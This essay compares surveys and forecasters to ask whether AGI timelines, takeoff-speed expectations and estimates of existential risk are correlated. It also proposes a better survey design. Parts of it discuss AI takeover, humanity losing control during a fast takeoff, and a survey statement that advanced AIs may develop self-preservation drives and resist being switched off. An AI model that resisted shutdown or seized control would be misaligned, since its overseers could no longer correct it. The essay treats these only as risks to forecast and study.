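| Group | Responses | Milestone 50% likely by | Superintelligence within 2 years | Superintelligence within 30 years | Existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in conferences on AGI | 72 | 2040 | 15% | 90% | 24% |
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 2048 | 10% | 60% | 18% |
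| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 | 2050 | 5% | 55% | 6% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 | 2050 | 5% | 50% | 8% |

The groups that expected the milestone sooner also expected a faster takeoff and more risk. This is the pattern Kokotajlo thought there should be, but four groups are weak evidence about individuals. People go to AGI conferences partly because they take rapid progress and its dangers seriously, so the groups could differ in this way even if the three views were unrelated within each group.

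The AGI group's members expected AI to have more extreme effects on the world, both good and bad, so their answers don't look like general pessimism. They gave an extremely good outcome a 28% probability, compared with 17% in the philosophy group and 20% among the most-cited authors.

Some of the most sceptical people refused to take part. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote that he wouldn't think of responding to "such a biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom urged 28 non-respondents to reply, but only three did, too few to show how the missing experts differed. If people who expect late AGI, a slow takeoff and little risk tend not to respond, a survey misses one end of the range of views and will probably understate the correlations.

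Two forum polls point the other way on takeoff. *Quick Polls on AI Timelines* asked when AI would be able to do the intellectual tasks that expert humans do now, and when the singularity would occur. The median answers were 2035 and 2038.5 on the Effective Altruism Forum, and 2030 and 2040 on LessWrong. The gap between the medians was therefore ten years on LessWrong, where timelines were shorter, and three and a half years on the Effective Altruism Forum. The polls were informal, they didn't define the singularity, and the difference between two medians isn't the median length of takeoff. LessWrong users may also have had a less demanding idea of expert-level AI in mind, which would lengthen the gap for the reason Cotra gives.

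*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is based on interviews with 25 leading researchers at AI companies and universities, who were divided on the risks, the timelines and whether an intelligence explosion is possible. Semi-structured interviews don't produce numbers to correlate, but they can show why people combine their views as they do, which could help explain a correlation found in a larger survey.

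### The AI Impacts surveys

The largest surveys are by AI Impacts, which since 2016 has questioned researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and in leading journals. In 2023 it asked some of them how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave probabilities high enough to raise the mean to 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

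According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, everyone who completed the survey answered two of four versions of a question about outcomes of this kind. Comparing each person's two answers would give some idea of how noisy estimates of p(doom) are.

Optimistic and pessimistic views overlapped in the 2023 survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction, while 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good ones. Respondents also disagreed about whether faster or slower AI progress would be better for humanity. If many researchers don't believe that extra time makes AI safer, there is less reason to expect their timelines and risk estimates to correlate.

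Changes between surveys offer a rough test of the link between timelines and risk estimates. In AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2059. In the next survey, a year later, the date was 2047. McAleese guessed that each year of alignment research lowers the risk by about one percentage point. By that estimate, losing 12 years should raise p(doom) by about 12 points. But the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, although one version of the 2023 question gave 10%.

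This suggests that researchers' timelines have little effect on their estimates of risk, but there are other explanations. Many people choose round numbers such as 5%, so the median can stay the same even when other answers change. Different people answered each survey, and some researchers may have found reasons for optimism that offset their shorter timelines.

The latest survey may not fit this pattern. AI Impacts ran it in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose subtitle describes advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The writer Hanania, discussing what appears to be the same survey, reports a median probability of extinction or extreme disempowerment of 10%, with a quarter of researchers at 1% or below and a quarter at 25% or above. If the questions are comparable, researchers became more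 worried about risk as their timelines shortened. But a shift in both medians doesn't show that the same researchers shortened their timelines and raised their p(doom).

### Heninger's check of the 2022 data

Heninger looked at individual answers. In a footnote to his post, he lists three pairs of questions from the 2022 survey that he had checked for correlation:

1. The chance that technological progress is ten times as fast two years after human-level AI, and the year by which human-level AI is 50% likely.
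2. The chance that AI is vastly smarter than humans within two years of human-level AI, and the chance of human-level AI within 20 years.
3. The chance that humans go extinct because they lose control of human-level AI, and the chance of human-level AI within ten years.

Heninger wrote that the answers "didn't look correlated" and gave no coefficients. He compared takeoff with timelines in the first two pairs and risk with timelines in the third. He didn't compare takeoff with risk, where the causal argument for a correlation is strongest.

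His check makes a strong correlation among these researchers unlikely, but not a modest one. After allowing for noisy answers, the links between the forecasts might produce an observed correlation of 0.17 to 0.19. One view would then account for only 3% or 4% of the variation in the other, which few people could see on a graph.

He wasn't sure what the result meant either. The researchers might have had several detailed models, or not even a simple one. He also thought the survey was probably the wrong place to look, because most machine learning researchers don't work on AI safety, and someone who has rarely thought about takeoff may not have a mood about AI doom that could shape their answers. He wanted a survey of safety researchers with more than two questions, and another to test whether people who are pessimistic about one field are also pessimistic about others.

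### The graph, the poll and the Metaculus question

The only evidence about safety researchers in Heninger's post is a graph that Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute shared on Twitter in 2022. The graph came with the description "wildly out-of-date and chock full of huge outrageous errors". It seemed to show some correlation between answers to two questions related to doom, with people falling into two clusters. Heninger wrote that anyone who took the graph more seriously than they probably should could see it as evidence for a general factor, and for most people having a p(doom) close to 0 or 1. He didn't think the graph would be strong evidence even if it were accurate.

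The correlation is harder to interpret because respondents fall into two clusters, and it may appear only when the two are pooled. The groups might differ in their models of AI, their moods or the forecasters they follow.

In his comment on Heninger's post, Kokotajlo wrote that he was surprised people's views weren't more correlated. He cited two other sources, linked only as "this poll and this metaculus question", and it isn't clear which ones he meant.

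The poll may have been one that LessWrong opened to its readers in November 2020, in which Kokotajlo took part. Readers gave their probabilities that AGI would cause an existential catastrophe and that takeoff would be slow by Christiano's definition. They also estimated the risk separately for slow and fast takeoffs. Each answer appeared under the reader's name, so someone could have compared each reader's answers across questions. But the poll covered timelines only indirectly, for example by asking whether deep learning would lead to AGI without further major insights.

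Kokotajlo may well have meant the Metaculus question on how the existential risk from AGI depends on when it arrives. That question is about how forecasters think timing affects risk, not whether people's views on the two are correlated. He might instead have meant one of the site's questions on the time between weak AGI and superintelligence.

Those questions show why it is risky to combine forecasts from different people. *Will transformative AI come with a bang?*, an essay written for a contest on Metaculus, compared several median forecasts from the site. Users expected a weak form of AGI in 2042 and a stronger form in 2057. They also expected superintelligence to follow the weak form within 13.5 months on one question and 7.15 months on another. Together, these forecasts put superintelligence in about 2043, some 14 years before the stronger form of AGI, although superintelligence is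 much harder to achieve.

The essay suggests that different people may have answered the different questions, or that each person's answers may have been consistent until Metaculus combined them. Either way, the site's median forecasts can't show what any one person believes about timelines and takeoff.

### Field's survey of AI experts

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field looked directly for correlations between experts' opinions. Field emailed 1,090 people, and 111 took the survey. Most of those invited had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Field also contacted about 100 doctoral students, some personal contacts and the safety researchers on a Cambridge fellowship. About two thirds of the respondents were academics. In this survey, AGI meant AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best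 human scientists.

Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale. Field found two clusters of opinion. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future AIs won't have goals of their own, that humans can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent tended to expect advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

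The statement closest to a timelines question was "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", which 42% of respondents agreed with. Field describes this belief as "highly correlated with other beliefs". But the statement combines a forecast with a judgement about how much AGI matters. Two people who expect AGI in 2045 could answer differently because one thinks 20 years is plenty of time to prepare. Someone who thinks the risks are small will also find it easier to agree, whenever they expect AGI, so the wording itself creates part of the correlation.

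The "timelines" variable in Field's results records when respondents *want* someone to build AGI, not when they expect it. People in the tool cluster preferred shorter timelines, which is unsurprising because people who think AI is safe have less reason to delay it. This preference doesn't conflict with Kokotajlo's claim that people who expect AGI soon should be more worried.

Another statement, that existing machine learning paradigms can produce AGI, relates more closely to how difficult AGI is to build. Safety researchers averaged 3.57 out of five on it, academics 2.40 and people in industry 2.29. Safety researchers also disagreed most strongly that the risks are overstated, averaging 1.57, compared with 3.27 among academics and 3.57 in industry. This fits the idea that people who think AGI is within reach worry more. But every average for the safety researchers is a multiple of one-seventh,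 which suggests that only seven of them answered. Field also didn't ask about takeoff, so the survey can't show whether takeoff speed connects the two views.

Many respondents didn't know the main ideas in AI safety. Field asked about "instrumental convergence", the tendency of AIs with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Only 21% knew the term well or fairly well, while 63% had at most heard of it. (The paper's abstract says that only 21% had heard of it, which is too low.) The more familiar people were with the idea, the less they agreed that the risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in this opinion.

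Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from rejecting it. The reverse is also possible, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. In the survey, each respondent read one of four texts, chosen at random. Three warned about the dangers of technology, and one was an ordinary news article about AI. Respondents' opinions moved slightly towards concern afterwards, but the changes weren't clear enough to establish an effect, and the results were similar across the texts. Reading a short extract is a weak test of what years of reading might do, but the results give little support to the idea that unfamiliarity causes most of the scepticism.

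### Concerned and sceptical forecasters

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Participants also forecast when AGI would arrive, but the institute's best-known results compare the two groups and don't show whether individuals who expected AGI sooner also gave higher chances of extinction.

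*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* is the full report on the institute's later project, which had 11 concerned participants and 11 sceptics. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters. The median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% among the concerned participants and 0.12% among the sceptics. The institute chose people who disagreed strongly, so the project can help explain their disagreement but can't show how common any combination of views is.

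Both groups expected powerful AI this century. The concerned group gave an 88% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the sceptics gave 90%. They disagreed much more about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics therefore expected an extremely slow takeoff in terms of AI's effect on the world.

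The difference between the groups therefore fits a link between fast takeoff and high p(doom) better than a link between short timelines and high p(doom), although two groups might both expect powerful AI by 2100 and still disagree by decades about when. The institute identified four main sources of disagreement:

- how long it will take AI to far surpass humans in every relevant field
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction
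- how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone
- how well society will respond to the danger

Only the first is directly about timing. On the question about severe harm over the next thousand years, the gap between the groups narrowed to ten percentage points. The narrowing suggests that timing matters a great deal, but the question also covered outcomes less extreme than extinction, so nobody can say how much of the change came from the longer period and how much from the broader outcome.

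*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey, begun on 20 April 2026, of the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Respondents forecast when AI would succeed at least 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. Experts and superforecasters also gave similar dates for a demanding form of AGI, with medians of 2050 and 2047 respectively, assuming it arrives before 2100.

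Superforecasters in these groups now have slightly shorter timelines than experts. In the 2022 tournament and in METR's pilot survey, they gave much lower probabilities of disaster than experts did. If that is still true, timelines can't explain why experts are more worried. The comparison is loose because the groups didn't contain the same people, and superforecasters may have raised their risk estimates since 2022.

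On another question, the average expert predicted that 23% of panelists will say in 2030 that AI most closely matches a "rapid" progress scenario, as commenters on *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* discuss. The institute first reported this as the probability of rapid progress and later corrected the wording. The answers are forecasts of panelists' opinions rather than of takeoff speed, so a forecaster could be sure that progress will be rapid but expect most colleagues to describe it differently. Correlating these answers with p(doom) would therefore partly measure how experts expect their colleagues to answer.

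### What a decisive survey would ask

A survey that could settle how strongly the three views correlate would need to put every question to every participant. It should describe each milestone without using the word AGI. For example:

1. By what year is it as likely as not that AI could do all the work of the research staff at a leading AI company?
2. How many months after that will AI surpass the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks?
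3. If AI reaches the first milestone, how likely is it to cause human extinction or permanently take control from humans within the following 20 years?
4. How many times more effective compute than today's largest training run will the first milestone take, and does it depend on an idea that nobody has had yet?
5. How would the answer to question 3 change if the time in question 2 were under a year, or over five years? How would it change if AI reached the first milestone before 2030, or after 2045?

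Questions about risk "by 2100" build in a correlation between timelines and risk estimates, which the 20-year period in question 3 avoids. Suppose two people both think AGI would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe soon after it arrives. One gives a 95% chance of AGI arriving early enough to cause one by 2100, and the other gives 40%. Their probabilities of a catastrophe by 2100 are 9.5% and 4%, even though they agree about how dangerous AGI is.

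Answers to question 5 show how large a correlation participants' own reasoning can justify. Suppose participants on average put p(doom) at 20% with a fast takeoff and 10% with a slow one. People who are sure of a fast takeoff should then have a p(doom) about 10 percentage points higher than people who are sure of a slow one. If the actual gap is 35 points, something else must explain the other 25, such as general pessimism or different views about how hard alignment is.

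The same question allows a check on each person's consistency. If "fast" means that takeoff takes less than some fixed time, and "slow" means that it takes longer, then

p(doom) = P(fast) × p(doom if fast) + P(slow) × p(doom if slow)

Someone who gives a fast takeoff a 30% chance, and puts the existential risk at 20% if takeoff is fast and 10% if it is slow, should have a p(doom) of 13%. If they answer 30% instead, they haven't derived their p(doom) from those beliefs. Heninger suspected that many people make this mistake. To detect it, the survey would have to ask for the probability of a fast takeoff as well as the expected length of takeoff.

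Varying the order of the questions could also test whether mood influences the answers. Half of the participants, chosen at random, would give their p(doom) first, and the other half would give it last. The order wouldn't change the causal links, but thinking about doom first should bring out a general mood. So if answers to the other questions correlate more strongly in the group that gives p(doom) first, mood is probably influencing them.

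The survey should also include the unrelated questions that could reveal a general factor of pessimism, and ask participants whose forecasts they rely on. It would need several hundred people, some of whom should answer again a month later to show how noisy the answers are. The organisers should recruit machine learning researchers, safety researchers and superforecasters separately, report the correlations within each group, and publish the individual answers anonymously.

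Researchers could begin with the raw data that Müller and Bostrom posted online, which include answers on timelines, takeoff and risk from about 170 people, enough to detect a correlation of roughly 0.2. The answers are more than 13 years old, and many of the respondents had never seen an AI that could hold a conversation. Researchers could still use them to check whether the pattern across the four groups also holds within each group.

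## How individual forecasters combine and revise the three views

Surveys rarely record the reasoning behind respondents' answers, but some forecasters publish theirs along with their dates, takeoff estimates and risk estimates. The table compares eight such positions. The dates refer to different milestones, and a blank cell means the statements in that row include no comparable view.

| Forecaster | Timeline | Takeoff | P(doom) | Link between the views |
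|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI Researcher likely in 2027 unless developers slow down (November 2026) | AI as good as top experts at virtually everything may follow within months (November 2026) | 70% (2024); loss of control more likely than not if companies keep racing (July 2026) | Too little time to solve alignment |
| Eli Lifland | Superhuman AI Researcher, median 2027 (November 2026) | Automated Coder to superintelligence: 30% within a year, 60% within three (December 2025) | | Companies aren't on track to align AI by then |
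| Paul Christiano | Superintelligence within a year: one in three if nobody slows down (November 2026) | Perhaps a year if AGI comes within ten years (earlier estimate) | Takeover: 22% (2023); about 50% on the fastest path (November 2026) | People may lose control while AI is improving rapidly |
| Ajeya Cotra | Self-sufficient AI population more likely than not by 2036 (January 2026) | | | Fast progress would let AI develop overwhelming weapons |
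| Steven Byrnes | Needs a new kind of algorithm, so not imminent (2025) | Very fast | High | The missing algorithm explains the delay, the speed and the danger |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares | No date | Abrupt (Yudkowsky) | Near certain if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods (2025) | Nobody knows how to align it |
| Scott Alexander | AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs: 50% by 2034 (2026) | Four years from there to AI that beats the top geniuses in most fields (2026) | About 33% (2023) | AI's help with research affects both dates and speed |
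| Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor | No date | Effects spread over decades (2025) | They reject such estimates | Slow adoption leaves time to respond |

Kokotajlo, Lifland, Christiano and Cotra fit the expected cluster. The other four positions combine the views differently, each for a reason.

Byrnes expects both a later AGI and a very fast takeoff. In *Foom & Doom* (2025), he argues that large language models won't lead to superintelligence because researchers are still missing an algorithm that learns more like the human brain. He expects this algorithm to need little computation because the brain itself runs on modest hardware. He guesses that going from the first impressive version to superintelligence might take no more than 30 person-years of research. He also expects this AI to learn mainly from rewards instead of by imitating human writing, which would make it more ruthless than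 a language model. If he is right, the extra years before AGI help less than they seem to, since much of today's alignment research is about the wrong kind of AI.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. They think the date is much harder to predict than the outcome. Moving AGI from 2028 to 2048 would barely change their p(doom), unless people used those 20 years to find very different methods or to stop anyone from building it. They resemble the forecaster in the earlier example who considers alignment almost hopeless.

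Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, has more moderate views. In *My AI Opinions*, he estimates a 25% chance that AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs will arrive by 2027, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045. He calls this AGI and estimates how long several later developments will take after it arrives.

| From AGI until | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
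|---|---|---|---|
| AI actually does half of knowledge-work jobs | 3 years | 10 years | |
| AI is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields | 1 year | 4 years | 10 years |
| AI could produce a century of technological progress in a year | 2 years | 10 years | 50 years |
| Humans could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them | 3 years | 10 years | 50 years |

Alexander therefore expects AI to surpass human geniuses before ordinary firms have finished adopting AGI. His reasons also connect timelines to takeoff, because AI that speeds up its own development would bring AGI sooner and get it past human level faster, while a shortage of computing power could delay both. If he learned that AGI would arrive in 2028, he should expect a shorter takeoff than his median of four years, even though neither of his medians is extreme.

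Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to become very capable, but in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they argue that its effects will take decades to spread. Companies have to turn a new method into products, and people and organisations then have to change how they work, which happens especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They expect society to have time to respond to AI much as it has responded to other technologies. Their view has the same structure as Cotra's argument about takeoff speed, but they reach the opposite conclusion because they expect slow change. Since they reject any p(doom), a survey that required a number would either leave them out or record a guess they don't believe in.

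Among these eight positions, worry about existential risk goes with fast takeoff more consistently than with short timelines. Byrnes, for instance, is very worried but doesn't expect AGI soon. The causal links also suggest that worry is more strongly correlated with takeoff speed than with timelines, but a correlation can't be estimated from eight positions chosen for their variety.

### Kokotajlo and Lifland, April 2025 to November 2026

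People differ in both causal reasoning and temperament, so comparing them doesn't show which one produced a given combination of views. Following one person over time holds temperament roughly fixed. If their takeoff and risk estimates change when their timelines do, a lifelong tendency to pessimism can't explain the change.

The best record of how individual forecasters combine and revise these views comes from the AI Futures Project. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027, superintelligence follows by early 2028, and humanity loses control in one of two endings. Lifland, a co-author, recalled on the AXRP podcast (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. By publication, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028. According to Astral Codex Ten's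 *Introducing AI 2027*, other members of the team had later medians and also expected automation to go more slowly, so longer timelines went with slower takeoff even within this small group.

The next table gives Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median forecasts for the Automated Coder, the harder milestone of a Superhuman AI Researcher, and AGI. AGI here means AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

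| Stated in | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Full automation of coding | | 2030 |
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July 2025 | AGI | | 2033 |
| November 2025 | AGI | | 2035 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | end of 2028 | about 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

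Dates in different rows are not directly comparable if they are for different milestones. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had become slightly shorter, even though Kokotajlo's date moved from mid-2028 in April 2026 to the end of 2028 in August. The August date is for a harder milestone.

Lifland's expected takeoff lengthened along with his timelines in 2025. In April, his median for AGI was one year after his median for full automation of coding. By the turn of the year, the gap was about two and a half years. This gap is only a rough measure of takeoff, but the direction of the change is clear. The AI Futures Project explained that in its new model, AI speeds up research less before it fully automates coding. It estimated that improvements to the model had moved its median for full coding automation by roughly three to five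 years, and that they had changed its views more than new evidence about AI had.

Lifland moved the model's date for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, to allow for mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. The model also gave a 26% chance that superintelligence would follow within a year and a 43% chance within three years. He raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model left out AI's effects on hardware and the wider economy. He thus made the timeline forecast less alarming and the takeoff forecast more alarming, for separate reasons, whereas an overall mood should have pushed both in the same direction.

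Kokotajlo's intuition was that full coding automation was less than five years away, but he lengthened his timelines because he thought the model was probably right and his intuition wrong. He trusted the model less on takeoff than on timelines.

Some journalists treated the new dates as a change of mind about the danger. HotNews.ro reported in the headline of *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026) that the expert who had made a grim forecast about humanity's future had changed his mind. Kokotajlo had only written that things seemed to be going somewhat more slowly than in *AI 2027*. The New York Times had reported his p(doom) as 70% in 2024, and his later statements are too imprecise to show a small change. McAleese estimates that two extra years of preparation would lower the risk by only about two percentage points.

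In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought the dates forward again. The length of coding task that AI can complete was doubling faster than Kokotajlo and Lifland had assumed. Both had used a median doubling time of 5.5 months. Kokotajlo cut his to 4 months and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo. He had thought an Automated Coder would need an 80% success rate on tasks that take a human three years, and he reduced that task length to one year.

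This time takeoff hardly changed. The medians for AGI and the Automated Coder both moved about a year and a half closer, so the gap between them stayed about the same. Kokotajlo changed some other settings, which made his takeoff slightly faster, but the update describes these changes as minor. The new evidence was mostly about coding, and it is weak evidence of how quickly AI will improve once it has automated coding. If the forecasters had simply become more alarmed in general, their takeoff forecasts should have shortened too.

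A second method the project uses links the two forecasts automatically by adjusting both for the same measured pace of progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared real events with the scenario and found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. If that continued, the takeoff that *AI 2027* had placed within 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, lasting about a year and a half instead of one year. When they later raised the estimate to roughly 75%, the same calculation implied an earlier start and a 16-month takeoff. They didn't rely on this calculation alone, because they expected growth in computing power and staff to slow.

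### The update of November 2026

On 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, the AI Futures Project brought its dates forward again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from METR's figures that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. In August, the estimated chance of such a large speed-up by November had been less than 4%, even under Kokotajlo's settings, which gave the shortest timelines. The speed-up came about five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario, which events had seemed to be lagging behind.

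All the authors now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They gave AGI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. They reached these forecasts by comparing several methods:

- Extending the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line gave July or September 2027, even without any further acceleration from automation.
- Extending the productivity gains that AI company staff report gave mid-2028. Staff may exaggerate these gains.
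- Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated gave late 2027.
- Keeping only the runs of their own model in which AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026 gave February 2027. Requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May as well gave a later date, because it implied slower growth than most of those runs contained.

The last method shows how one piece of evidence can change both forecasts. In the model, settings that make AI speed up research strongly before it takes over also tend to make the takeoff faster. Discarding the runs with a weak speed-up therefore gives both an earlier date and a faster takeoff. But this relies on the part of the model's range its authors had considered least likely. They accept that the model is wrong somewhere but couldn't firmly identify where, so the remaining runs may have matched the new figure for the wrong reasons.

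The published probabilities imply a fast takeoff. Suppose one author gives a 70% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives before 2028 and a 50% chance that AGI does. Since AGI comes later, it arrives before 2028 in about 71% (50/70) of the cases where the AI researcher does, so usually within months of it. In April, Lifland's medians for the Automated Coder and AGI were about three years apart.

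The authors gave no new p(doom), though they became more alarmed. According to thezvi, Lifland wrote that he was very worried humanity might lose control of its future within three to twelve months, and Kokotajlo wrote that he was "scared, sad, and angry". They are worried because they think companies aren't on track to align a Superhuman AI Researcher by 2027, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would be extremely dangerous. They also think China could probably steal the method for training it. These arguments justify a higher p(doom), but expecting the dangerous period to start sooner would be enough to make someone fear losing control within a year.

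Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes thezvi, drew a weaker conclusion from the same evidence. He thinks a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not, and that losing control of the future that year is possible but unlikely. He complained that many people were only now responding to what the companies had been saying for months, and that some were overreacting. He hasn't seen a plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if developers build it in 2027. His assessment of the risk therefore depends on how much time is left, and he thinks there will probably be more than the AI Futures Project expects.

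### Christiano's and Cotra's statements

Christiano used to be the leading advocate of slow takeoff and a relative sceptic about short timelines. In October 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that there was a 15% chance by 2030, and a 40% chance by 2040, of AI capable of building a Dyson sphere, a structure that would capture a star's energy. In *Paul Christiano* (2026), he told Patel that there was about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development didn't slow. He thought the risk of an AI takeover in that year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and considerably more than 10% if developers went ahead at full speed.

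He gave a longer-term view in three public lectures that November, which Christiano and Wiblin published in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026). He saw a high risk of takeover within three years and thought much of that risk came after the first year. He thought the odds of takeover would be roughly even if the world built AI as quickly and easily as it could. He hoped that precautions would make takeover much less likely, and stressed that no model or historical record could determine the number.

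BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that, besides the METR report, he cited mathematics, where he thought AI had produced more advances in October than the field had made in the previous decade. He called this a warning shot because AI research resembles mathematics and might speed up in the same way, although it is messier and depends more on computing power.

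Headlines such as that of Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, concentrate on the risk for a single year, which is very sensitive to timelines. Roughly,

risk of takeover within a year = chance of superintelligence within a year × chance that it takes over soon after

Christiano's 2023 forecast of 15% by 2030 is about 2% a year. Multiplying that by 22%, the overall probability he then gave to takeover, gives a one-year risk of about 0.5%. If the 2% rises to 33% and the 22% stays the same, the one-year risk is about 7%. The change in his timeline could therefore account for most of the increase to 10%, even if he considers superintelligence, once it exists, no more dangerous than before.

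His p(doom) may also have risen, but his figures don't prove it. The 22% covered all the ways AI might develop, while the coin flip applies only to the fastest. Someone can believe both if they think the risk is much lower on slower paths. Learning that the world is on a fast path should then raise their p(doom), even if they still think each path is as dangerous as before.

Christiano's case is unusually informative about takeoff speed because he connected short timelines to fast takeoff before the evidence for short timelines arrived. Kokotajlo recalled him saying that if AGI came within ten years, he would expect the takeoff to last perhaps a year. Christiano's timelines have since become much shorter, and he now talks about a rapid intelligence explosion, as his earlier statement implied. He can't have invented the connection to fit his new timelines. thezvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's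 November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, likewise finds that, apart from the timing, Christiano describes a world much like the one he might have described in 2016.

He also gives causal reasons for linking speed to risk. He expects people to lose the ability to control AI at some point during a rapid intelligence explosion. Slowing down partway would be risky because AI companies' security is too weak to stop others from stealing the systems or the methods behind them, and governments may not notice the danger in time. These problems would be easier to solve with a few more years of preparation. His main hope is that AI systems will solve alignment during the explosion, since he doubts that any current approach is more likely than not to work.

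Cotra's timelines have been getting shorter for years. Her 2020 report had a median of 2050, and she moved her own median to 2040 in 2022. After the METR report, Mother Jones quoted her as writing that some of the evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". She was describing the result of a simple extrapolation, not giving her median.

She linked the speed of progress to risk as she had in her earlier essay. If AI research goes through the feedback loop, she expects the resulting systems to develop new weapons very quickly and to overpower humanity easily. Mother Jones quotes no probability from her, so these statements don't show how much her p(doom) has moved. She works at METR and also called for far more and better evidence.

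### A small group reacting to the same evidence

These forecasters aren't independent of one another. Cotra and Christiano are married, Cotra's employer produced the assessment that prompted the AI Futures Project's update, and Alexander helped write *AI 2027*. On timelines, Alexander mostly defers to the AI Futures Project. He prefers Lifland's later dates to Kokotajlo's, partly because he more often agrees with Lifland in conversation and partly because he can't fully follow Kokotajlo's argument that a shortage of computing power won't slow research.

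Influence also spreads quickly to people outside the group. The day after Patel released the interview, Häggström (2026) wrote in *Timelines are getting crazy short* that it had given him further reason to shorten his own timelines. A survey in late November would have counted Christiano and Häggström separately as having become more alarmed, though Häggström was partly responding to Christiano. Reporters also tend to quote people whose views have changed dramatically, and forecasters who read the METR report and kept their old dates are harder to find.

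A stronger feedback loop in AI research shortens both timelines and takeoff, so evidence of such a loop affects both forecasts. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a forecaster makes this connection explicitly. After concluding that AI was further along than expected, and useful at a lower level of capability, the forecaster also predicted faster progress for the rest of the year. A careful forecaster should revise both forecasts together in response to this kind of evidence, though fear might lead someone to make the same revisions.

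Contrary evidence is a better test. OpenAI's report of a much smaller speed-up came out within two weeks of METR's, and Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that forecasts like the AI Futures Project's greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. Forecasters who accept such findings should predict both later dates and slower takeoffs, as Lifland did in 2025, and should worry somewhat less because there is more time. A forecaster who shortens both timelines and takeoffs after alarming news, but finds reasons to dismiss reassuring news of equal quality, is probably responding to more than the evidence.

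We could learn even more from news that directly affects only one of the three forecasts. Suppose researchers found a much better way to align AI that didn't change how capable it was. Kokotajlo's p(doom) should fall, but his date for a Superhuman AI Researcher should stay the same. If he also changed that date to several years later without any new evidence about capabilities, the most likely explanation would be his general outlook.
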